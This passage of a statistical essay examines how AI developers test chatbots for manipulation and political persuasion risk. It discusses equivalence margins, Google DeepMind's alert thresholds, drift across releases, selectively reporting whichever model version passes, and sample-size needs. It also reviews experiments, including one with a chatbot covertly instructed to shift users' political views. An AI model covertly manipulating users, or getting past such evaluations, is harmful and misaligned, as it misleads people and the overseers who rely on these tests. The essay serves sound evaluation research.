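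To its credit, Google DeepMind also calls the manipulation level exploratory and the research behind it nascent. Its decisions include a "safety margin", which allows for uncertainty in its tests and threat models and is not the margin of an equivalence test. It also had outside testers send Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harms to democracy, and they found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. But those tests show what the model will write, not how it affects people.

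Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and the company said so, which shows that the thresholds are not a formality. If the company published the manipulation threshold with a confidence interval, anyone could quickly check the claim. Outsiders can already repeat much of the work, because Google DeepMind has released the materials for its later experiments. King (2026) announced the release in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, and also cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

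Publishing the alert threshold would also let outsiders see whether it has changed. Under the 2026 framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may update the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, for example if a test turns out to be easier than its designers thought, but drug regulators distrust margins that change after the results are in. A developer that wants to keep the threshold secret could deposit it with a regulator or auditor before the experiment starts.

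### How influence can grow while every comparison passes

Successive models can each show no significant difference from the one before, even when the total change is large. Suppose that the first model changes the minds of 30% of people and that each new model adds 3 percentage points. After five releases, the newest model changes the minds of 45%, and the odds ratio between it and the original is 1.9. With 210 people per model, each comparison with the previous release would have about a 90% chance of a non-significant result, and all five would be non-significant about 60% of the time.

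Bigger experiments would not solve this problem if developers kept the same comparison. Suppose each release has to pass an equivalence test against its predecessor with a margin of 5 points. A model that adds 3 points is within the margin, so it will nearly always pass in a large enough experiment. Since the margin limits only the increase at each release, the total increase over many releases has no limit. Medical statisticians call the corresponding problem in drug trials "biocreep", in which a slightly worse drug wins approval and then becomes the standard for judging the next one.

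Keeping one comparator fixed solves this problem. In the example above, an experiment that compared the fifth new release with the original model would detect the 15-point difference about 90% of the time, with only 210 people per group. AI developers can do this more easily than drug companies, because a stored model does not change and they can include it in every experiment.

The flashcards can also serve as a fixed baseline for comparing models, as long as Google DeepMind keeps the cards, the topics and the type of participant the same. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 3.6, but persuasiveness may have changed between November and February. If each figure came from a separate experiment with about 210 chatbot users and 189 card readers, the true odds ratio for the newer model could be up to about 1.6 times that of the older one.

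This uncertainty matters for how Google DeepMind uses its alert thresholds. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, if a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. It calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer. The assumption holds only if the buffer is larger than the growth between tests. If the critical level corresponds to an odds ratio of 10, and the data can't exclude growth by a factor of 1.6 from one test to the next, the alert threshold should be no higher than about 6.

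In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI systems are now, or were even three months ago. The framework allows Google DeepMind to test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress speeds up.

Not every new version gets its own assessment. The framework calls for one if a version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company thinks the change could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash in its model card for three Gemini 3.5 audio models.

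That is sensible for software that transcribes or translates speech, since it doesn't produce arguments of its own. It would be harder to defend for a voice assistant that holds long conversations. General benchmarks may not reveal a change in persuasiveness, and King lists audio among the things the company still has to study.

### Testing several versions of the same model

Google DeepMind tested multiple versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development. Whether this weakens the evidence depends on what a developer does with the results. If every version has to pass, the developer needs no statistical correction, for the same reason that TOST needs none. The company's statement about alert thresholds seems to cover all the versions it tested, which would make the evidence stronger.

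An assurance test is less reliable if a developer can keep testing versions and release whichever one passes. If five versions all have effects exactly at the margin, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten versions, it is 40%. The version that passes is no safer than the others, but a report that mentioned only that version would look convincing.

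A developer can prevent this by preregistering the experiment, which means publicly recording the plan before collecting data. The plan would name the version that counts, the outcomes, the margin and the number of tests. But developers often can't predict how many versions they will need, and they may want to stop an experiment early if the answer is clear. Statisticians have developed sequential methods for these situations.

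Alpha spending divides the 5% error rate among several tests. A developer that expects to test five versions could allot 1% to each, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 standard errors to 2.33. Researchers can divide the error rate in a similar way when they look repeatedly at accumulating data from one experiment. If they looked five times and stopped as soon as the model passed at 1.645, a model exactly at the margin would pass about 13% of the time. A cut-off of 2.12 at each of five evenly spaced looks brings that back to 5%. They could also allot very little of the error rate to early looks, so that the final cut-off stays close to 1.645.

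A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recalculated as participants arrive, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true effect. Researchers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason. However, the interval at any given sample size is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

The table applies these methods to the earlier example, with 210 people per model, 30% changing sides and no observed difference. The last row is approximate and assumes a common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be tightest at this sample size.

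| Testing plan | Cut-off (standard errors) | Upper bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 1.645 | 7.3 |
| Five looks at one experiment | 2.12 | 9.5 |
| Five versions, spending 1% on each | 2.33 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited looks with a confidence sequence | about 2.8 | about 12 |

These corrections protect the public by making it harder to clear a model, but only because the test starts by assuming that the model is harmful. In an ordinary significance test, they would have the opposite effect. If a developer corrected its comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the number of versions, it would need stronger evidence to declare a difference, so a null result would become more likely.

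### What other 2026 safety reports measure

The Gemini 3 Pro report covered manipulation in about three pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 11 pages on the manipulation capability level alone, as well as separate parts on threat models, on getting the model to perform at its best and on independent testing. The April framework added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. Manipulation does not yet have a tracked level.

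xAI, the developer of Grok, uses a test without human participants. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reports results from MakeMeSay, a game in which one AI model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns. The attacker can't say the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. Because the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation, xAI concludes that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

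The reasoning works only if every model that can manipulate people also does well at this game. Tricking a small model into saying a word is quite different from changing a voter's mind, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Grok 4.20 might also have scored low because it was reluctant to play, or because the instructions did not bring out its full ability. xAI states no margin and does not report how many games the models played, so readers can't calculate an upper bound even for the game.

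Outside researchers have tracked how readily models attempt persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT and Claude models had improved since an earlier round of tests while Gemini had become worse. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues than its predecessor. A developer can reduce such attempts through training, but it would still need an experiment on people to put an upper bound on the effect of those that remain.

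## Choosing the smallest effect that matters, and counting the participants it requires

Anyone who wants to show that a chatbot's influence is too small to matter must first choose the smallest effect that would matter. Google DeepMind presumably did this privately when it set its alert thresholds. An election is a good example to work through publicly because the harm is easy to define and the calculation is short. The resulting limit depends heavily on how many people talk to the chatbot, and testing it can require more participants than any persuasion experiment described so far has had.

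### From one conversation to an election result

Suppose a share f of voters talk to a chatbot that favours one of two candidates, and each conversation raises a voter's chance of choosing that candidate by e percentage points. The candidate's share of the vote rises by fe percentage points and the opponent's falls by the same amount, so the gap between them changes by 2fe.

Suppose 20% of an electorate of one million, or 200,000 people, each have one conversation with the chatbot. If e is 0.25 points, 500 of them switch sides and the gap moves by 1,000 votes, or 0.1 points. To rule out a shift of 0.1 points or more, researchers therefore have to show that e is below 0.25 points, or fewer than one switched vote per 400 conversations.

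The limit on e is much higher for a chatbot that few people use. If only 1% of voters talk to it, e can reach 5 points before the gap moves by 0.1 points. If half of them do, e must stay below 0.1 points.

Measured effects are far above the strict end of this range. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (American Enterprise Institute) describes an experiment in which a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that experiments in four countries moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. These experiments measured stated preferences, not votes, and people who already support the candidate have less room to move. But if e were 3.9 points for everyone who talked to the chatbot, reaching just 1.3% of voters would move the gap by 0.1 points.

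The choice of 0.1 percentage points is itself a judgement. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a gap of about 0.009 percentage points. An effect smaller than 0.1 points could have changed that result, although most elections are not nearly as close.

The formula also leaves out much that could change the total effect. People may talk to the chatbot repeatedly or pass its arguments on to friends, which would increase the effect. The other candidate may also have a chatbot, and the two could largely cancel out. Anvari and colleagues argue in *Not all effects are indispensable* that researchers who call a small effect important should spell out the mechanisms that could amplify or counteract it, so that others can check the reasoning. The same applies to a developer who calls a small effect unimportant.

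### Getting people to talk to the chatbot

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which voters must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to have the conversation.

In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

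The researchers then measured what it costs to start such a conversation. They tried recruiting through Prolific, adverts on Meta's platforms, and Meta adverts that offered $1 to take part. They compared these costs with the price of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

| Way of reaching voters | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
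| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta adverts with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta adverts without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the range for chatbots is $48 to $75 in the published version of the study.

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its effect outside a survey, where nobody has to pay attention, while the video would keep only 1%. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. At the median estimate of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and they become cheaper than every chatbot method in the table once they keep more than about 2% of their effect. Assumptions that favour the chatbot are cautious in a risk assessment, and the researchers are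 open about them, but the figures don't establish that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes.

Scale was a bigger obstacle than cost. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with the payment, 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. If those 130 million people were the whole electorate, f would be 0.9% and the gap would move by about 0.09 points, just under the limit of 0.1. Advertising and payments would cost roughly $4 million, about 0.2% of the $1.9 billion that AEI says campaigns spent on online political advertising in the 2024 cycle. Response rates might fall in a campaign that large, and Chen and colleagues suspect that people responded better to a university than they would to a party.

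People come to a general-purpose assistant with questions, so its developer doesn't have to pay to reach them, and f could be large even if e is small. When testing the assistant, the developer can't rely on the cost of exposure to keep the total effect down, and needs the strict limit on e.

The margin also depends on when the effect is measured. If effects fade in the same proportion as one that falls from 13 points to 5 over five weeks, an effect of 0.65 points just after a conversation would be 0.25 points on an election day five weeks later. A developer could then justify a margin of 0.65 points for ratings taken immediately, but only with evidence that its own chatbot's effects fade at the same rate.

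### Other ways to set the margin

The election calculation bases the margin on harm to society. A margin can also come from a comparison with persuasion that people already accept, such as political advertising. This comparison suits the question of whether chatbots add to existing risks, and the first experiment by Chen and colleagues can serve as an example.

The chatbot and the video did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). On a five-point scale, the chatbot's effect was 0.363 and the video's was 0.349, and the p-value implies that the difference has a standard error of about 0.027. The upper bound on the chatbot's advantage is therefore 0.014 + 1.645 × 0.027, or about 0.058 scale points, which is 17% of the video's effect. The chatbot would pass a test with a margin of 20% of the video's effect and fail one with a margin of 10%. In a second experiment, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and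 real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds, the adverts did slightly better on a similar scale. The upper bound on the chatbot's advantage was below zero, so the data excluded any advantage.

The video and adverts were persuasive too, so neither result shows that the chatbot had little influence. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, because newer AI systems have since outperformed professional canvassers.

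The margin can also be based on cost. If a campaign can win a vote for $100 with adverts and a chatbot conversation costs $2.39, the chatbot is worth using only if it persuades more than 2.4% of the people it talks to. If adverts cost $7 per vote, the break-even point rises to about a third, so the margin is only as reliable as the estimate of what adverts cost per vote.

Psychologists sometimes define the smallest effect that matters as the smallest change that people notice in themselves. Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect*, applied this to mood. Participants rated their mood twice, several days apart, and said whether it had changed. Among those who said it had changed "a little", ratings had moved by just under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Researchers could ask the same question about opinions after a conversation with a chatbot.

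This makes sense for a treatment that is supposed to make people feel better. It is a poor basis for a safety claim about persuasion, because critics of manipulation worry partly about influence that people don't notice. It also fits votes badly, because an average effect of 0.25 points can mean that one person in 400 changes sides and the rest stay where they were, rather than that everyone shifts imperceptibly.

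### What the law says about harm

European law offers a possible threshold, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes it as high and partly very subjective. Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or manipulative methods if their aim or result is "materially distorting the behaviour" of people, in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, so an experiment that measures effects could be relevant evidence.

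The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the prohibitions. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding. They explain significant harm through examples, which can't be used to derive a margin in points. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, systems unlikely to cause such harm include companion chatbots that are designed to be engaging but don't manipulate, and music recommenders that avoid depressing songs.

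The average effect may be the wrong quantity to test, because a chatbot could barely shift the average user and still seriously harm one user in several thousand. Detecting such rare harm requires a different kind of test.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with manipulation more directly. Its signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also describe how each risk could play out, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports recent discussions of how to build realistic tests of manipulation for chatbots, third-party apps and AI agents. Such scenarios could supply the missing f, since anyone writing them would have to specify who uses the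 system and how.

However, the Code lets companies set the threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable and reduce it if it is not.

### Letting the budget decide

When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggested in 2017 that they use the smallest effect their resources allow them to test reliably. With 100 people per group and 80% power, this gives a margin of 0.41 SD in either direction.

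On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 27, that margin is 11 points. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots set to persuade people moved their views by 9.4 points on average, so a developer using this margin could certify those chatbots as having no meaningful influence. The developer would also get a wider margin by spending less on the experiment.

Lakens meant the proposal as a starting point for psychologists. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* treats a margin of this kind as a matter of resources. Researchers can use it to show that an effect is too small for others to study with the samples they usually collect, but not that the effect is unimportant.

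A related method for replications, called small telescopes, sets the margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If a larger replication rules out an effect of that size, the original study was too small to provide good evidence of any smaller effect. The margin depends entirely on the original study's sample size, so the method gives no information about harm.

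### Whether margins are too arbitrary to use

With so many methods available, a developer could pick whichever gives the widest margin. Campbell and Gustafson explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that even an honest researcher has difficulty choosing, because a margin that is too wide makes the claim meaningless and one that is too narrow leaves the test with little power.

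Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, calls choosing the margin dishonestly "ROPE-hacking", after the region of practical equivalence, which is the range of effects inside the margin. Preregistration doesn't prevent it, because researchers can preregister a range that is too wide. Careless choices are also common. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, a review of psychology studies that tested whether effects were larger than a stated minimum, found that many lacked a proper justification for that minimum. In some studies, researchers had set the minimum after collecting their data.

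Critics could reasonably conclude that researchers should report only the confidence interval. An interval contains more information than a pass-or-fail verdict, and readers who disagree about the margin can each apply their own.

But a company that releases a chatbot must have already accepted some level of influence, and leaving the margin out of the report only hides that level. Researchers also need a margin to plan the experiment. Without one, a developer could run an experiment as small as Team B's, truthfully report the wide interval, and leave readers to work out that the study was too small to be useful.

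It is better for a developer to report the margin it chose in advance, whether the chatbot passed, and the smallest margin with which it would have passed. In his chapter, Lakens also recommends always giving the tested range alongside the conclusion, because a claim of no meaningful effect is much weaker with a margin of 0.9 SD than with one of 0.2 SD.

When researchers state no margin, they can claim no effect from estimates that would fail an equivalence test, as Fitzgerald's own study shows. Fitzgerald examined 135 claims of no effect from the abstracts of 81 articles, published between 2020 and 2023 in five leading economics journals, then reproduced the 876 estimates behind the claims and ran an equivalence test on each. With a margin of 0.2 SD, between 36.1% and 38.5% of the estimates failed on average, depending on how the articles were weighted. With a margin of 0.1 on a correlation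 scale, between 60.9% and 63.3% failed.

Imprecise estimates caused more of the failures than large estimates did, so a failure doesn't mean that the claim was wrong. The median respondent in Fitzgerald's survey of 62 researchers predicted failure rates of 35% to 38%, about three times the 11% to 13% that they considered acceptable.

Fitzgerald chose conventional margins, which could be called arbitrary, as any margins could, so he recalculated the failure rate for a range of them. On the correlation scale, the rate fell to the level that researchers would accept only when the margin reached 0.317, which is larger than nearly three quarters of published effects in economics. People can therefore disagree about the right margin and still accept that many of these claims lacked support.

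Abadie argues in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics* that failing to find a significant effect can be more informative than finding one when datasets are large and hardly any effect in the field is exactly zero. This holds for a study large enough to give a narrow interval around zero. Such a study would also pass an equivalence test, so the two approaches seldom conflict in practice.

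The best protection against a convenient margin is to have someone else choose it. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or the people affected what the smallest meaningful effect would be, and using the median answer. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 57 memory researchers in their study could settle on a smallest meaningful effect once they had suitable materials.

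Drug regulation shows that a margin can work even if it is partly a convention. There is no biological reason for the limits for a generic drug to be exactly 80% and 125%, but the rule is useful because it applies to every company and no company can change it after seeing the data.

With a stated margin, a study can also show that a chatbot is harmful. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, which adds tests of whether the effect lies beyond the margin in either direction. If the margin is 2 points, a 90% interval from −1 to 1 shows that the effect is small enough, and a 95% interval from 3 to 7 shows that it is too large. An interval from 0 to 5 is inconclusive, so the developer has to collect more data.

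### How many participants a margin requires

A chatbot passes a one-sided test with a 5% error rate if its estimated effect is at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin Δ. Estimates vary around the true effect δ, and 90% of them fall below δ plus 1.282 standard errors. For a 90% chance of passing, δ must therefore be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors below Δ.

For two groups of n people, the standard error is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation. Substituting this and solving for n gives:

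n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (Δ − δ)²

Here z₁₋α is 1.645 and z₁₋β is 1.282. If the chatbot has no effect, n is about 17.1 divided by the square of the margin in SD units, so halving the margin quadruples the number of people required.

The table shows the number of participants required per group for several margins. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a vote in a close race, one SD is 50 percentage points, so the election margin of 0.25 points is 0.005 SD.

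| Margin (SD) | Margin in points of vote share | One-sided test | TOST | One-sided test with a baseline measurement (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 430 | 540 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,710 | 2,160 | 870 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 6,850 | 8,660 | 3,490 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 171,000 | 216,000 | 87,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 685,000 | 866,000 | 349,000 |

TOST needs about 26% more participants than a single test against the upper bound, because a chatbot with no effect can fail TOST at either the upper or the lower bound. Keeping the total chance of failure at 10% allows only 5% at each bound, which raises the normal quantile in the sample-size formula from 1.282 to 1.645.

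These numbers assume that the true effect is exactly zero, which is optimistic for a system that discusses politics. If the true effect is half the margin, researchers need four times as many people. With 1,710 people per group and a margin of 0.1 SD, a chatbot with a true effect of 0.05 SD would have only a 43% chance of passing the test. Developers of harmless chatbots can run smaller experiments, which seems fair. But a developer that expects a small effect should recruit more people, or it will probably get an inconclusive result.

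The easiest way to reduce the number of participants required is to take a baseline measurement. If people's ratings before and after the conversation have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the required number by 1 − r². In the experiment on AI labels, the gain in precision corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which reduces the number by roughly half. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it by 81%. However, some people may stick to their first answer to be consistent, which would make the chatbot look less persuasive than it is.

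Even with help of this kind, ordinary online experiments cannot recruit enough people to rule out an effect the size of the election margin. The test needs 685,000 people in each group, or about 130,000 if voting intentions before and after had a correlation of 0.9. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, according to Chen and colleagues. To rule out a shift as large as Bush's lead in Florida, with 20% of voters exposed, researchers would need some 85 million people per group, far more than the six million who voted there.

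Money is less of a problem. At $2.39 per participant, the two groups of 685,000 would cost about $3.3 million in total, which a leading AI company could easily afford. It could also recruit participants from its own users, if they agreed to take part in an experiment on their political views.

An experiment that is too small to test the ideal margin can still support a more limited claim. With 77,000 participants, about as many as Hackenburg and colleagues had in 2025, researchers could reliably test a margin of about 1.05 points of vote share. A chatbot that passed could shift the gap between the candidates by up to 0.42 points if 20% of voters discussed the election with it, but by less than 0.1 points if fewer than 4.7% did. A developer could claim that the shift was below 0.1 points as long as it monitored the share of voters who discussed the election with its chatbot and withdrew the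 claim if that share reached 4.7%.

### Why the choice of outcome matters as much as the margin

All these calculations assume that the experiment measures the behaviour that could do harm, but most persuasion experiments measure attitudes. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared attitudes with behaviour in two experiments with 17,950 responses in total.

Chatbots tried to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the voting system. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. People in the second experiment could also direct a small donation, and the share who gave it to the organisation behind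 the petition rose by 6.1 points.

Attitudes changed much less, with support for the petition rising by 0.15 SD in the second experiment. With about 8,000 people in persuasive conversations and 2,000 in the control group, the standard error would be at most about 0.025 SD, so the upper bound is no higher than about 0.19 SD. A developer that measured only attitudes and used the conventional margin of 0.2 SD would have certified these chatbots' effect as negligible, although they persuaded about one extra person in five to sign a petition.

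The researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. In the second experiment, the correlation between the two effects across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18 (p = 0.68). The rough 95% interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79, so this null result is also imprecise. Showing with 90% power that the correlation lies between −0.5 and 0.5 would take about 39 strategies. For this question, recruiting more people per strategy would not make up for having only eight strategies.

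Direct comparisons between strategies are better evidence that changes in attitudes can be a misleading guide to changes in behavior. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give people facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for chatbots given other instructions, but both increased signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second, giving facts was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

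One explanation is that the chatbots affected the two outcomes in different people. They changed attitudes mainly among those who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Someone who already agrees may still need a push to act. A further check by the researchers indicated that this pattern was not simply because supporters' ratings were already near the top of the scale.

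The same could happen in an election if a chatbot persuades a candidate's supporters to turn out. An extra supporter at the polls changes the gap by one vote, while a voter who switches sides changes it by two. With 20% of voters exposed, the limit for turnout would be about 0.5 points rather than 0.25. An experiment that asked only which candidate people preferred could miss this effect.

These participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the effects may be smaller for harder decisions or outside a survey. The effects are still large enough that a developer should test behaviour as well as attitudes and set a separate margin for each outcome. If the chatbot must pass on three unrelated outcomes, with 90% power for each, a harmless chatbot would pass all three only 73% of the time. Restoring the overall chance to 90% would take about 40% more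 people.

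## An eight-week field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. It tested a chatbot with hidden political instructions in a setting where people chose what to discuss, as they do at home. In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the subject and pay people to discuss it with a chatbot. When people choose for themselves, the chatbot could follow its hidden instructions only if politics came up.

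Kalla, a political scientist at Yale University, randomly assigned people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

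Records of real chatbot use are more realistic than laboratory studies, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains that they are poor evidence of cause and effect. Kalla's experiment used random assignment and ran for eight weeks, during which the topic came up only when it naturally would. The covert chatbot comes close to manipulation because its users did not know its purpose, although its arguments may have been sound.

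### How small an effect the data can exclude

Kalla's abstract gives neither an upper bound nor a margin for the "little effect" in the title, but the number of participants allows a rough estimate of the bound. With equal groups of about 1,053 people, the standard error of the difference between the covert and unmodified chatbots is √(2/1053), or 0.044 SD. Since the estimated effect is 0.034 SD, the upper bound is 0.034 + 1.645 × 0.044, or about 0.11 SD. If Kalla adjusted for initial attitudes, and these correlated at 0.7 with final attitudes, the bound falls to about 0.085 SD.

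The result is null under either assumption. The 95% interval is −0.05 to 0.12 SD without the adjustment and −0.03 to 0.10 SD with it.

The real bound could be somewhat higher or lower. People tend to drop out of long studies, and only 66% of participants in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues completed the follow-up survey five weeks later. If Kalla's 3,160 includes everyone who started, a similar loss would leave about 690 people per group, which would raise the bound. But the people who had the open conversation had already used the unmodified chatbot. If Kalla measured their attitudes just before that conversation, including them could double the size of the comparison group and lower the bound.

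| People compared (covert, unmodified) | Upper bound without adjustment (SD) | With a baseline correlation of 0.7 | With a baseline correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 and 1,053 | 0.11 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| 690 and 690, after dropout | 0.12 | 0.097 | 0.073 |
| 1,053 and 2,107, with a double comparison group | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.061 |

All of these bounds are below 0.15 SD, the margin that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose for their AI label, so the data probably exclude an effect that large. None is below 0.05 SD, and with a margin of 0.1 SD the result would depend on the group sizes and the baseline adjustment.

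An experiment of this size was very unlikely to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 SD. With 1,053 people per group and no baseline adjustment, the estimate would have to be below −0.02, meaning that people moved away from the chatbot's position. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, which is 0.016 below the margin, the sample-size formula gives 17.1 / 0.016², or about 67,000 people per group, for a 90% chance of passing. Adjusting for a baseline measure that has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome would reduce this to about 34,000.

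Hardly anyone except an AI company could run an eight-week experiment that large. Testing several policies at once would require fewer participants. Suppose the chatbot covertly argued about five of ten policies, drawn at random for each participant, and researchers measured attitudes to all ten. If a person's attitudes to different policies were roughly independent, 3,160 people would provide 15,800 ratings of policies the chatbot had argued about and 15,800 of policies it had not. With the baseline adjustment, an estimate of 0.034 SD would have an upper bound of about 0.047, just inside the margin. However, participants might be more likely to notice the persuasion if the chatbot argued about five policies.

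On the yes-or-no question, the standard error is at most about 2.2 percentage points if the groups were the same size and no one dropped out. The upper bound on the 1-point shift is then at most about 4.6 points, or 3.6 with the baseline adjustment.

### What the open conversation shows about the experiment

The open conversation serves as a positive control. If its standard error is also about 0.044 SD, the 95% interval for its effect is 0.27 to 0.45 SD. Participants' views on this policy could therefore change, and the outcome measure could detect the change. The experiment also gives strong evidence that the covert chatbot was less persuasive than the open conversation, by roughly 0.24 to 0.41 SD.

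The control's effect shows that the experiment could detect persuasion from one concentrated conversation. But it doesn't show how often the economic policy came up during the eight weeks, so participants may not have received much covert persuasion.

Researchers can check this by counting the conversations in which the topic arose and the arguments the chatbot made in them. A second language model could do the counting, as one did for manipulative cues in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Researchers could also add a group whose chatbot covertly steers conversations towards the policy. If that version changed people's minds, the small effect of Kalla's version would probably be due to a lack of opportunities to persuade.

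The open conversation differed from the covert treatment in its openness, its focus on one subject and its timing. Openness probably didn't make it more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling participants that it would try to persuade them changed its effect by −1.8 points, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −6.1 to 2.5. The usual reduction in belief was about 11 points, so the data are compatible with the warning halving the effect. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing the chatbot's intent removed about half of its effect.

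Focus is a more likely explanation. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI was much less effective when instructed to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments, but halving the length of its replies made no credible difference. A covert chatbot might therefore need only a few factual paragraphs to change someone's mind, provided it has an opportunity to write them.

The timing may also have favoured the open conversation, which came at the end, when some of the covert arguments would already have been weeks old. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. If Kalla measured attitudes straight after the open conversation and its effect faded at the same rate, 0.36 SD would become 0.13 to 0.15 SD a month later. That would be about four times the covert effect instead of more than ten times.

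### Being assigned the chatbot and hearing its arguments

The 0.034 SD figure is presumably an intention-to-treat effect, meaning that it averages over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. It could be small because the arguments were weak or because few people encountered them.

If the chatbot affected only the participants who raised the topic, and they were a share p of all participants, the average effect on them was 0.034 / p SD. That is 0.07 SD if half of the participants raised it. If only about 9% did, the covert arguments were as effective for them as the open conversation was for the people who had it.

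Dividing by p also magnifies the uncertainty. An upper bound of 0.11 SD for everyone becomes 1.1 SD if only 10% of people raised the topic. Researchers can get a more precise answer by comparing users of the covert chatbot who raised the topic with users of the unmodified chatbot who raised it. This comparison is fair as long as the two chatbots behave identically until the topic first comes up, because the covert instructions then can't affect who raises it. Comparing people who raised the topic with people who didn't would be a mistake, since the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

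The table assumes 1,053 people per group, no baseline adjustment and the same estimate from both methods.

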